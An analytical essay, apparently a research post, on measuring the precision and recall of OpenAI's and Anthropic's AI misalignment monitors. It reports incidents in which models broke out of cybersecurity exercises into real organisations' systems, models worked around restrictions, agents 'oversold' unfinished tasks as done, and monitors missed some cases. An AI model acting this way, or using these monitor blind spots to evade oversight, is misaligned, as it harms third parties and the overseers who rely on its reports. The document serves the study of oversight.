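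The monitoring had also changed. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 now ran the monitor that reads inputs, while Opus 4.6 still ran the other. April's recall figures for the input monitor therefore describe a version that Anthropic has since replaced, and bounding the new version's miss rate requires a new test. The change from the older to the newer monitor in April raised recall on most test sets but slightly lowered it on two of the MonitorBench sets, so a more capable model may well catch more attacks, but not necessarily on every set.

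According to the same summary, roughly half of the text from Anthropic's common agent tools reached this monitor at some point. The monitor could still see part of more than half of all attacks, because an attack can take several steps. If it read a random half of an agent's steps, it would read at least one step of a five-step attack 97% of the time, though one step might not be enough to recognize the attack. Planting whole attacks in live traffic would measure the combined effect of coverage and recognition without assuming how many steps a monitor needs to see.

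On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. That should raise coverage, the first factor in end-to-end recall, but it could lower a later factor. According to the August summary, researchers still manually reviewed about 50 transcripts a week. If the monitors read more traffic but researchers review no more transcripts, the second stage has to discard a larger share of the flags. Its April result of 4 of 5 came from a day with fewer flags.

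## OpenAI's monitor for coding agents: estimating precision when almost no alert is real

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures for a monitor that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the work of its internal coding agents. The monitor reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of the session ending. It assigns any suspicious behaviour a category and a severity level, and alerts staff. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), the monitor covered more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic and had read tens of millions of trajectories (OpenAI's word for transcripts) over five months.

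About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from internal red-teaming. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

Moderate alerts came from between one in 10,000 and one in 90,000 trajectories, if "tens of millions" means 10 to 90 million and a conversation is the same unit as a trajectory. Nearly all trajectories are harmless, so the monitor's false-positive rate at moderate severity was at most about 0.01%.

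The staff who answer alerts also need to know what share of them are real, called precision, and these figures don't provide it. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming and the other 400 were false alarms. Precision would be 60% for all 1,000 alerts but zero for those from ordinary work. Tarre doesn't say how many alerts came from red-teaming, or how many of the ordinary ones reviewers judged to be real. Two OpenAI posts from July and August, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), give no newer count of alerts.

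### Precision from prevalence, recall and false positives

Suppose agents produce N transcripts, a share π of which are attacks. The monitor has recall r and false-positive rate f, so it flags

attacks: N × π × r

harmless transcripts: N × (1 − π) × f

Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two. N cancels, which leaves

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Take a monitor that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a thousand, and suppose one transcript in a million is an attack. Then

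precision = 0.0000009 / (0.0000009 + 0.000999999) ≈ 0.0009

so about one alert in 1,100 is real.

The alert is still strong evidence. Dividing the attacks flagged by the harmless transcripts flagged gives the odds that an alert is real:

odds after an alert = π/(1 − π) × r/f

With these numbers r/f is 900, so an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 900, from about one in a million to about 900 in a million.

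Lowering the false-positive rate can improve precision far more than raising recall can. Raising recall from 90% to 100% improves precision from one in 1,100 to one in 1,000, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth improves it to about one in 110. Precision is also a poor guide to recall. If the monitor caught only 45% of attacks, its precision would fall to one in 2,200, and reviewers would probably not notice.

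Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging evidence for something without considering how common that thing is. Axelsson imagined a system that writes a million log records a day and has two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to a break-in. Even a detector that caught all of these records and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of about two-thirds. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed break-ins do.

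### Why test-set precision does not carry over

Testers often build a test set from equal numbers of attacks and harmless transcripts. This makes π one half, so precision reduces to r/(r + f), which is close to 100% for any reasonable monitor. The table assumes a recall of 90%.

| False-positive rate | Precision when half the transcripts are attacks | Precision when one in a million is | False alarms per 10 million transcripts |
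| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 98.9% | 1 in 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 1 in 110 | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.999% | 1 in 12 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 99.9999% | 1 in 2 | 10 |

A tester could in principle work backwards from the second column to f and then to the third column, but in practice the test would be much too small. Suppose it has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless transcripts, and the monitor raises no false alarms. The measured precision is 100%, but the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is 0.3%, so precision in deployment could be anywhere from one in 3,300 to nearly 100%.

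Ordinary traffic gives a much better bound on f because there is so much of it. If at least 10 million real trajectories triggered no alert at OpenAI's highest severity level, the false-positive rate at that level is probably no more than 3 in 10 million. If one trajectory in a million is an attack and recall is 90%, an alert at that level would then be real at least 75% of the time. That minimum falls to 14% if recall is only 5%, and to 3% if recall is 90% but only one trajectory in 100 million is an attack.

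### What counts as a real alert

Prevalence also depends on what reviewers look for. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents and found severe "overselling" in 1.8% of sessions. Overselling means making overconfident, misleading or false claims, such as saying an unfinished task is done. A monitor for overselling with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 94%. With the same rates and one attack in a million, precision would be 0.09%.

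The precision of OpenAI's moderate alerts depends heavily on what counts as a real alert. Tarre reports that OpenAI found its models too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task, but found no evidence of motives beyond the task. Precision could be high if an alert is real whenever an agent oversteps its instructions, but OpenAI's account implies that it is zero so far if an alert is real only when an agent was scheming.

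OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, documentation for outside developers who use a similar system, explains that an alert means the agent's actions need review and does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions. A company that publishes a precision figure should therefore also publish how its reviewers defined a true positive.

### Raising precision in layers

A single monitor can hardly reach the low false-positive rates at the bottom of the table without missing many attacks, so companies filter in several layers. OpenAI described such a system in August. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which are slower and need more computing power. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

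NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* later described the monitor as having four layers. OpenAI designed the detectors in the first layer to catch as much as possible, even if they raise false alarms. A language model then reviews the coding agent's recent reasoning and actions, and another agent investigates whatever that model flags.

Each layer multiplies the odds of an attack by its own r/f. The example below uses invented rates for three layers and assumes one attack in a million transcripts.

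| Layer | Attacks it passes on | Harmless transcripts it passes on | Share of attacks still in the pipeline | Precision after the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.002% |
| Second | 90% | 1% | 86% | 0.17% |
| Third | 90% | 1% | 77% | 13% |

Precision rises from one in a million to 13%, while recall falls to 77%. As with the recall of a whole pipeline, each layer's rates have to be measured on the transcripts that reach it, because a harmless transcript that two layers have flagged may well be flagged by the third. If the third layer flagged half of these harmless transcripts instead of 1%, the final precision would be 0.3%.

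The rates must also use the same unit. If a detector wrongly fires on one token in a million and its errors are independent, it will fire at least once in about 10% of harmless sessions of 100,000 tokens.

The precision a company needs depends on what it does with an alert. If one alert in 1,100 is real and a person needs ten minutes to read each, finding one attack takes about 185 hours. That could be worth the time to catch sabotage. Low precision is much more disruptive when an alert stops work. Under the August rules, a highest-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

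OpenAI's July system for long-running agents can also pause a session and ask the user to review it. OpenAI calls the first version deliberately conservative and says it has been tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. OpenAI can easily observe a drop in interruptions, but it would need planted attacks to detect a drop in recall.

### Estimating precision from a sample of alerts

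The formula requires a prevalence that nobody knows. A company can instead estimate precision directly by having people judge a random sample of m alerts from ordinary work. If k of them are real, the estimated precision is k/m. If none are, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/m, or 1% for a sample of 300.

A small sample of alerts usually contains no real attacks. In the example with one attack in a million, 10 million transcripts produce about 10,000 alerts, of which 9 are real. A random sample of 300 alerts contains none of the 9 about 76% of the time. The company would then report that precision is below 1%, which is correct, but this upper bound is more than ten times the true value of about 0.09%.

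When reviewers read a large share of the alerts, the upper bound on real attacks is tighter than the rule of three gives, because that rule assumes an endless supply of alerts. Suppose reviewers read a random half of the 10,000 alerts and find no attack. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 attacks among the 10,000. But if there were 5, the chance that all of them fell in the unread half would be only 1 in 32, so the upper bound is 4. Reading every alert removes the sampling error for that period.

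The precision estimate has to exclude planted attacks and red-team exercises. If a company has planted 100 attacks among its 10,000 alerts, a sample of 300 alerts will contain about three of them, so the estimated precision will be about 1% when the true precision is 0.09%. The company can leave the planted attacks in the reviewers' queue and remove them from the calculation after the reviewers record their decisions.

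The sample must also be random. Reviewers sensibly start with the most severe alerts, but the precision of those alerts is a poor guide to the precision of the rest. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 severe alerts and a random 300 of the 9,000 mild ones, and find no attacks in either group. The severe alerts then contain no attack the reviewers could recognize, but the mild ones could still contain about 90.

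### Reviewer mistakes and unclear cases

Reviewers make two kinds of mistake. Let s be the chance that a reviewer recognizes a real attack among the alerts, and e the chance that a reviewer mistakes a false alarm for an attack. If the true precision is P, the share of sampled alerts that reviewers label as attacks will be, on average,

q = Ps + (1 − P)e

When reviewers label no alerts as attacks, only s affects the upper bound on precision, which becomes about 3/(m × s). If reviewers recognize 70% of attacks, labeling none of 300 sampled alerts as attacks gives a bound of 1.4% instead of 1%.

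Even a small e distorts the estimate much more. If reviewers of the 10,000 alerts with 9 real attacks recognize 70% of the attacks but mislabel 1% of the false alarms, they will label about 6 real attacks and 100 false alarms as attacks. The apparent precision is then 1.06%, about twelve times the true value. The reviewers have the same problem Axelsson described for detectors.

If s and e are known, the equation can be solved for the true precision:

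P = (q − e) / (s − e)

The correction works acceptably when the behavior being counted is fairly common. The judges found overselling in 1.8% of sessions. If they caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other sessions, the true rate would be about 0.9%. The correction is nearly useless for attacks, because the apparent precision q (1.06%) is almost equal to e (1.0%). If e were 1.1%, the corrected precision would be negative.

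A better remedy is a second, more thorough investigation of every alert that a reviewer labels as an attack. In the example, that means about 106 cases, which is manageable. The second investigators may reject some real attacks, which would lower s for the whole review. If they also recognize 70% of attacks, independently of the first reviewers, the combined s is 49%.

Some alerts remain unclear even after investigation, often because reviewers agree on what the agent did but not on whether it meant harm. The company can calculate the bound twice, counting unclear cases first as harmless and then as attacks. For a sample of 300 with no confirmed attacks and 6 unclear cases, the upper bounds would be 1.0% and 3.9%. Publishing both shows how much the result depends on this judgement. If it published only one, the company could choose how to count the unclear cases after seeing which bound it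 preferred.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule treats unresolved alerts as real. This is a cautious response to a possible emergency, but it means the number of pauses is not a count of attacks, so a company shouldn't use it to calculate precision.

### From precision to prevalence

Precision and recall are connected through the attacks that the monitor flags. As a share of all transcripts, these can be counted in two ways, which gives

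flag rate × precision = prevalence × recall

The flag rate is the share of all transcripts that the monitor flags. Dividing both sides by recall gives an estimate of prevalence:

prevalence = flag rate × precision / recall

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) use this equation to estimate how often users get a chat model to break its safety rules. They measure precision and recall on labelled examples, then apply them to an estimated flag rate. When at least one user in a thousand was an attacker, their estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. They got similar accuracy for a second style of attack after refitting the correction for precision and recall.

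A company monitoring its agents would also have to estimate precision from its own ordinary alerts rather than from a test set, because precision depends on how common real attacks are.

The alternative is to label random transcripts until enough attacks turn up. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability of one in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million samples. The number of samples needed is about 100 divided by the probability, because a count of about 100 events has a standard error of about 10, or 10%. If one transcript in a million contains an attack, that means labelling about 100 million transcripts.

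Their own method needs far fewer samples. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones, each with a probability of about one in ten given the one before. Five such steps give a probability of about one in 100,000. At 20,000 samples per step, that takes 100,000 samples instead of 10 million. But each step requires new samples that resemble those closest to failure in the previous step. A company can't generate these from a record of ordinary work. It can produce them by running its agents in simulations, but the simulations might not match that work. A company also can't assume that misbehaviour is as common in ordinary work as in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases.

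### What finding no attacks implies

If reviewers have found no real attack, the estimated prevalence is zero, and an upper bound is more useful. Each transcript has a probability πr of being an attack that the monitor and its reviewers find. By the rule of three, finding none in N independent transcripts puts the 95% upper bound on πr at about 3/N, so the bound on prevalence is

π ≤ 3 / (N × r)

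Here r is the recall of the whole process, including the reviewers. For 10 million transcripts with no attack found, the bound depends heavily on it:

| Recall | Upper bound on prevalence | Attacks per 10 million at that rate | Upper bound on attacks already in these 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 in 3 million | 3.3 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.7 million | 6 | 4 |
| 5% | 1 in 170,000 | 60 | 58 |

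The second and third columns describe the underlying rate, which would also apply to future traffic of the same kind. The last column covers only past traffic. For example, if recall is 90% and there were two attacks, the chance of missing both is 1%, so we can rule out two missed attacks but not one.

A monitor with zero recall puts no bound on the number of attacks, because it would find none however many there were. The absence of alerts is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that planted attacks, or some other test, show that the monitor would have flagged a real attack.

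This requires surprisingly few planted attacks. The next table splits the 5% risk of error equally between the bounds on recall and prevalence, again for 10 million transcripts with no attack found.

| Planted attacks, all caught | Lower bound on recall | Upper bound on prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | None |
| 1 | 2.5% | 1 in 68,000 |
| 5 | 48% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 20 | 83% | 1 in 2.3 million |
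| 200 | 98% | 1 in 2.7 million |

Going from 20 planted attacks to 200 tightens the bound on prevalence by only about 15%, because recall is already 83% and can't rise much further. It matters much more whether the planted attacks are as hard to catch as real ones. If the monitor catches 98% of planted attacks but only 5% of real ones, the bound should be about twenty times higher. A tester with a limited budget would learn more from an absence of alerts by planting 20 realistic, varied attacks than by planting 200 easy ones.

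OpenAI's March figures include N but not r. If the monitor would have given its highest severity level to 90% of real cases of scheming, the figures imply that such cases probably occurred in fewer than one in 3 million trajectories. Tarre reports that the monitor performed perfectly in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI acknowledged that the test is easier for the monitor in several respects than real work. OpenAI also said that it could not yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests and red-teaming.

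The July post makes a similar claim with less evidence. OpenAI had paused internal access to a long-running model because of unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access with new safeguards. OpenAI says it observed no serious circumvention of safeguards over the next several weeks, but does not give the number of sessions. If there were 10,000 sessions and recall was 90%, the upper bound on prevalence would be about one in 3,000.

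The evidence on recall in that case comes from rerunning a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI gives no counts and notes that the model may not have misbehaved again in every rerun, so a recall figure would have to exclude any reruns in which the model behaved well.

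The case also shows that a bound on prevalence applies only to the models and tasks in the N transcripts. A new model that works for days at a time may misbehave in ways or at rates that its predecessors did not, so five quiet months with older models provide little evidence about it.

OpenAI has since widened its testing. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. The tests on attacks can supply r, and the traffic audits can supply precision. NDTV Profit reports that the strengthened system detected suspicious behaviour in a simulation of one earlier incident. Taken alone, one success in one trial gives a 95% lower bound on recall of 5%, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table for 10 million transcripts.

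NDTV Profit also reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer on for further review. Traffic from OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent, skips that layer. Reviewing a random sample can reveal a common failure of the first layer. If 1,000 attacks had passed it and the review caught 90% of those sampled, it would find about 45. Rare failures are much harder to detect this way. Each attack that passed the first layer would have only a 4.5% chance of being found, so as many as 65 could have passed even if the review found none.

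## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts: what was missed among the unflagged

OpenAI's random 5% review is one way to look for attacks that a filter missed. Anthropic could instead compare the results of three searches of its old transcripts, all done in 2026 for the same type of incident.

### Three searches, four incidents

The first search followed OpenAI's announcement on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, all within a day of starting. In each one, a model that was supposed to attack a fictional target in an exercise broke into a real organisation's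 systems. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, knew this.

The first search missed the fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the search relied on AI agents to go through the records because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose quickly. In August, staff were assembling transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently, when they came across a set that the search had left out. They scanned it and found an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

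Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity and many logs from training. A first stage checked them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

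Anthropic's finding of "no others" depends on where it draws the line for severity. In October, its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases that the company considers significantly less severe, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that Anthropic discovered them in late September, although at least one dated from 18 July. Neither account makes clear whether the 481 million transcripts included these cases.

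METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early November. Its initial agreement with Anthropic ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR published two other pieces about the company that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, describes that assessment as separate from the incident investigation.

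### Known incidents as test items

Anthropic knew about all four incidents before it ran the wide scan, so it could use them like planted attacks to check the scan's recall. The scan found all four. If the incidents are independent, the exact binomial method gives a 95% lower bound of 47% on its recall. The first search found three of the four, which gives a lower bound of only 25%.

Counting test runs instead of incidents makes both results look better. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, and 7 out of 7 would give a lower bound of 65%. But four of those runs were attempts at the same exercise, in which the same model attacked the same company, so a scan that found one would very probably find the others.

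Even the four incidents may not be fully independent, because they all occurred in one partner's exercises. If a scan were bound to find all of them or none, they would count as a single test, and the lower bound would be 5%. That is probably too pessimistic, since the incidents involved four different models that reasoned in different ways. For example, SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that two of the models described their surroundings as a simulation, but the model in the fourth incident never did.

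A bigger problem is that Anthropic found all the known incidents by scanning transcripts, so they include only the kinds that its scans can find and are not a random sample of all incidents. Suppose there were 12 incidents, 4 that such scans always find and 8 that they never find. Anthropic would know about only the first 4, and the wide scan would find all 4 again, but its true recall would be 33%, well below the supposed lower bound of 47%. Anthropic also designed the wide scan after studying the incidents, so the result has the same weakness as rerunning old planted attacks on a revised monitor.

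### Transcripts that the search left out

The first search's result of 3 out of 4 combines its coverage rate with its detection rate among the incidents it covered. It covered three of the four incidents and found all three, so the only known miss was the one it didn't cover. The detection rate is circular, since Anthropic knew about those three incidents only because the search had found them.

Planted attacks reveal this kind of failure only if testers add them before anyone selects the transcripts to search. Suppose a search leaves out 10% of the relevant transcripts and finds 95% of the attacks in the rest. If testers plant 100 attacks among the selected transcripts, the search will find about 95. If they spread the 100 over all the relevant transcripts, including those left out, the search will find about 86.

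Planting 29 attacks is enough to detect an omission of that size, because there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is among the omitted transcripts. The same number is enough to rule out a miss rate of 10%. The tester can then check whether the search ever read each attack it did not find.

It is difficult to plant attacks at random among transcripts that nobody has listed, because a tester who works from the searchers' list will leave out the same transcripts they did. It would be better for the company to stage an attack by having a scripted agent break into a machine the company owns, then letting the transcript go wherever such transcripts normally go. This resembles the covert airport tests, in which the item passes through every step of the checkpoint.

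But staged attacks test how the company stores transcripts now, and the fourth incident was seven months old when Anthropic found it. The company can measure an archive's coverage with harmless transcripts instead, because an omission like this one drops whole sets of transcripts, whether or not they contain an attack. If an evaluation partner keeps its own list of test runs, the company could pick 299 at random and look for each in the collection. If all 299 are there, the 95% upper bound on the share of that partner's runs missing from the collection is 1%.

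This is much easier than measuring recall, but it relies on the partner's list being complete. It also gives the share of all transcripts that the collection covers, and the share of attacks it covers could be lower. Anthropic's staff in effect made a comparison like this in August when they assembled a second set of transcripts for METR, although they didn't intend it as a test.

A clean result applies only to the transcripts that were searched. In August Anthropic reported that its monitors had found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling, the software that isolates a test from other systems. All four incidents happened in exercises that an outside partner had built. The September assessment leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to assess that incident separately.

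### Sampling the unflagged transcripts

The wide scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. An obvious way to look for missed attacks is to read a random sample of these transcripts. Lawyers call this an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, a party may have to hand over every relevant document, and its lawyers often use software to pick these out. They then read a random sample of the rejected documents to estimate what share are relevant.

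The method works well for lawyers because relevant documents are fairly common. Suppose software searches a million documents and picks out 100,000, of which 80,000 are relevant. The lawyers read 3,000 of the 900,000 rejected documents and find nothing relevant. By the rule of three, at most 0.1% of the rejected documents, or 900, are relevant. The software therefore found 80,000 of at most 80,900 relevant documents, a recall of about 99% or more.

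Now suppose that Anthropic's staff read 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts and find no attacks. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which looks low, but 0.03% of 472 million is about 141,000 attacks. (It is a coincidence that this matches the number of runs in the first search.)

For larger samples, it is simpler to work with the number of attacks. If M attacks are among the unflagged transcripts and staff read a random share φ of those transcripts, the chance that they come across none of the attacks is

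(1 − φ)^M

The upper bound is the largest M for which this is at least 5%. The scan found seven runs that contained attacks, so the lower bound on its recall is 7/(7 + M).

| Unflagged transcripts read, with no attacks | Upper bound on missed attacks | Lower bound on recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 141,000 | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 14,100 | 0.05% |
| 1 million | 1,400 | 0.5% |
| 10 million | 139 | 5% |
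| 100 million | 12 | 37% |

If a tester plants 20 attacks and the scan finds all of them, the lower bound on the scan's recall for attacks of that kind is 86%. Reading 100 million random transcripts would give a much lower bound.

Planting attacks is much more efficient than random sampling because, as with the benchmark scanners, only positive cases provide information about recall. Every planted attack is a positive case, but if the unflagged transcripts contained ten missed attacks, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including any of them.

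The table also assumes that readers recognize every attack they see, which is optimistic. If they recognize 70%, the upper bound for 10,000 transcripts rises to about 202,000. The model worked for 10 to 34 hours in each of the incident runs, and one run contained nearly 1,900 actions. Even at ten minutes a transcript, reading 10,000 would take one person about ten months.

A company could have a model read the sample instead. Claude had already reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, so it could presumably review another 9.2 million, chosen at random from the unflagged ones, for a similar cost. If it found no attacks, the upper bound would be about 150 missed attacks, provided that Claude recognizes every attack. The company would need to plant attacks to find out how many Claude recognizes.

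Attacks could also have been missed among the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, if the first stage flagged an attack and Claude then dismissed it. A sample of the unflagged transcripts wouldn't include these attacks. If a random sample of 10,000 dismissed transcripts contained no attacks, that would limit the number among all dismissed transcripts to about 2,800. The same result for the unflagged transcripts would give a limit of 141,000, because that group is so much larger.

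Reading transcripts from a small group that seems likely to contain attacks helps even more. All four incidents came from one partner's exercises. If 50,000 of the unflagged transcripts came from that partner (an invented figure), reading 10,000 of them and finding nothing would limit the missed attacks in that group to at most 13, but would set no limit for the other transcripts.

One advantage of a random sample over planted attacks is that it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what an attack looks like. If a scan missed a kind of misbehaviour that no tester had thought to plant, and it appeared in at least 1 in 3,300 unflagged transcripts, a random sample of 10,000 would have at least a 95% chance of including an example. Reading a modest sample for this purpose seems worthwhile, as long as nobody presents the result as a bound on rare attacks.

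### Estimating the total from two sources

Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the number of animals in a population they can't see all at once. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. If they later catch 50 fish and 10 have tags, the first catch apparently included about 20% of the fish, so the lake holds about 500.

To apply it to a monitor, the company needs a second source of real incidents, such as reports from employees. Suppose the monitor flags 40 incidents, employees report 20, and 16 are on both lists.

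| | Employees reported it | Employees did not report it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor flagged it | 16 | 24 |
| Monitor did not flag it | 4 | Unknown |

The monitor flagged 16 of the 20 incidents that employees reported, so its estimated recall is 80%. Dividing its 40 incidents by 0.8 gives an estimated total of 50. The two lists together contain 44 incidents, so an estimated 6 appear on neither. This is Mills's calculation for planted bugs, with the employees' reports in place of the bugs.

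The estimate requires that the two sources find incidents independently, but Anthropic's two searches were not independent. The first search found three incidents, and the wide scan found the same three plus one more. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that none are missing. But whenever a later search finds everything an earlier one did, the estimate equals the later search's own count. Anthropic designed the wide scan knowing what the first search had found, so the scan was almost certain to find those three again, however many incidents both searches had missed.

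OpenAI's claim that its monitor flagged everything employees separately reported fits the method better. According to IT Brief UK, the company says the monitor also found incidents that people might otherwise have missed. If the claim is right, the lower left cell of the table above is zero, so the estimated number of undetected incidents is also zero.

The strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of reports, which IT Brief UK does not give. With 20 reports, the 95% lower bound on recall would be 86%; with 5, it would be 55%. The reports also have to be independent of the monitor. If some employees reported an incident because they had heard about the monitor's alert, those reports would match its flags automatically. If OpenAI had used earlier reports to improve the monitor, those would also have to be excluded.

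Employee reports are useful test items because they involve real behaviour by real agents, so nobody has to argue that a constructed attack is realistic. They also arise in ordinary work before anyone selects transcripts, so they test both coverage and the monitor. But the resulting bound applies only to the kinds of incident that employees notice.

If employees notice any given incident with probability e, and the monitor misses M incidents, the chance that employees report none of them is (1 − e)^M. If e is 20%, an absence of such reports rules out more than 13 missed incidents at 95% confidence. If e is 2%, the monitor could have missed as many as 148. For behaviour that employees never notice, the absence of reports sets no upper bound.

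### Shared blind spots

Some incidents are probably easy for both employees and monitors to catch, and others are probably hard for both. GovAI's objection to OpenAI's comparison depends on this possibility. Suppose there are 200 incidents, 100 obvious and 100 subtle. The monitor flags 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, while employees notice 40% of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones.

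| | Incidents | Monitor flags | Employees notice | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious | 100 | 90 | 40 | 36 |
| Subtle | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 40 | 36 |

The monitor flags 36 of the 40 incidents that employees notice, so its recall appears to be 90%, but its true recall is 60%. Dividing the 120 incidents it flags by 0.9 gives an estimated total of about 133 instead of 200. The monitor and the employees have found 124 between them, so the company would conclude that about 9 remain undetected, when the real number is 76.

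The size of the error has a simple formula. Let r be the monitor's chance of flagging a particular incident and e the employees' chance of noticing it. On average, with many incidents,

estimated recall = true recall + Cov(r, e) / (average of e)

The covariance Cov(r, e) is positive if incidents that are easier for the monitor to catch also tend to be easier for employees to catch. In the example, it is 0.06 and the average of e is 0.2, so the estimate is 0.6 + 0.06/0.2 = 0.9, which is 0.3 too high. Collecting more reports does not reduce this error.

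If the second source tends to notice what the monitor misses, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too low, which is the safer error. A company should therefore choose a second source that works as differently from its monitor as possible. The organisations that an agent breaks into seem suitable because they have their own security systems and don't rely on the transcripts, though neither of the two that Anthropic reached in July had detected the activity. If outside organisations report nothing, the second list is empty and the method gives no estimate.

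The cases that Anthropic discovered in late September might be a better test, if it found them without the wide scan. Anthropic could report how many of them were among the 481 million transcripts and how many of those the first stage flagged. Because the cases are less severe, the result would be better evidence about the first stage, which looked only for signs of internet access, than about the second, in which Claude had to judge what the model had done.

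METR could provide a stronger comparison. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could search some of them by its own method without seeing which ones Anthropic's scan had flagged. Any incident METR found that the scan had missed would be direct evidence of a gap. If METR found only the same four, that would be reassuring to the extent that its method differed from Anthropic's.

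## Anthropic's monitors rerun on real incidents: when planted attacks are easier than real ones

Testers can rarely try a monitor on a real attack, but the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests left complete transcripts. In its September assessment, Anthropic reran several monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems.

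### Results of the rerun

Anthropic tested its cyber classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking, and auto mode, a safeguard in its coding product Claude Code that blocks dangerous actions. It also tested an offline monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8, followed by a second-stage filter. The table gives the share of each model's turns or actions that each system flagged or blocked.

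| | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model | Incidents caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% | 3 of 3 |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% | 2 of 3 |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged, share not given | 2 of 3 |

The cyber classifiers flagged all three transcripts, but this is weak evidence that they can recognize this kind of attack. They also flagged many turns from before the models had reached the internet, when the models were still doing the exercise as instructed. A classifier that flagged 40% of turns at random would have caught all three transcripts too. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much.

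Anthropic also says that its new blocking monitors, which look for attempts to escape a sandbox, reliably catch these behaviours, but it gives no count. It built the monitors after the incidents, as part of the changes it announced on 31 August. As with the wide search, catching the incidents that prompted the monitors is not an independent test of them.

The offline monitor most resembles the monitors in the April tests. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also expects it to catch unusually reckless actions like these. It would have flagged the Opus 4.7 and internal-model incidents but would probably have missed the Mythos 5 one.

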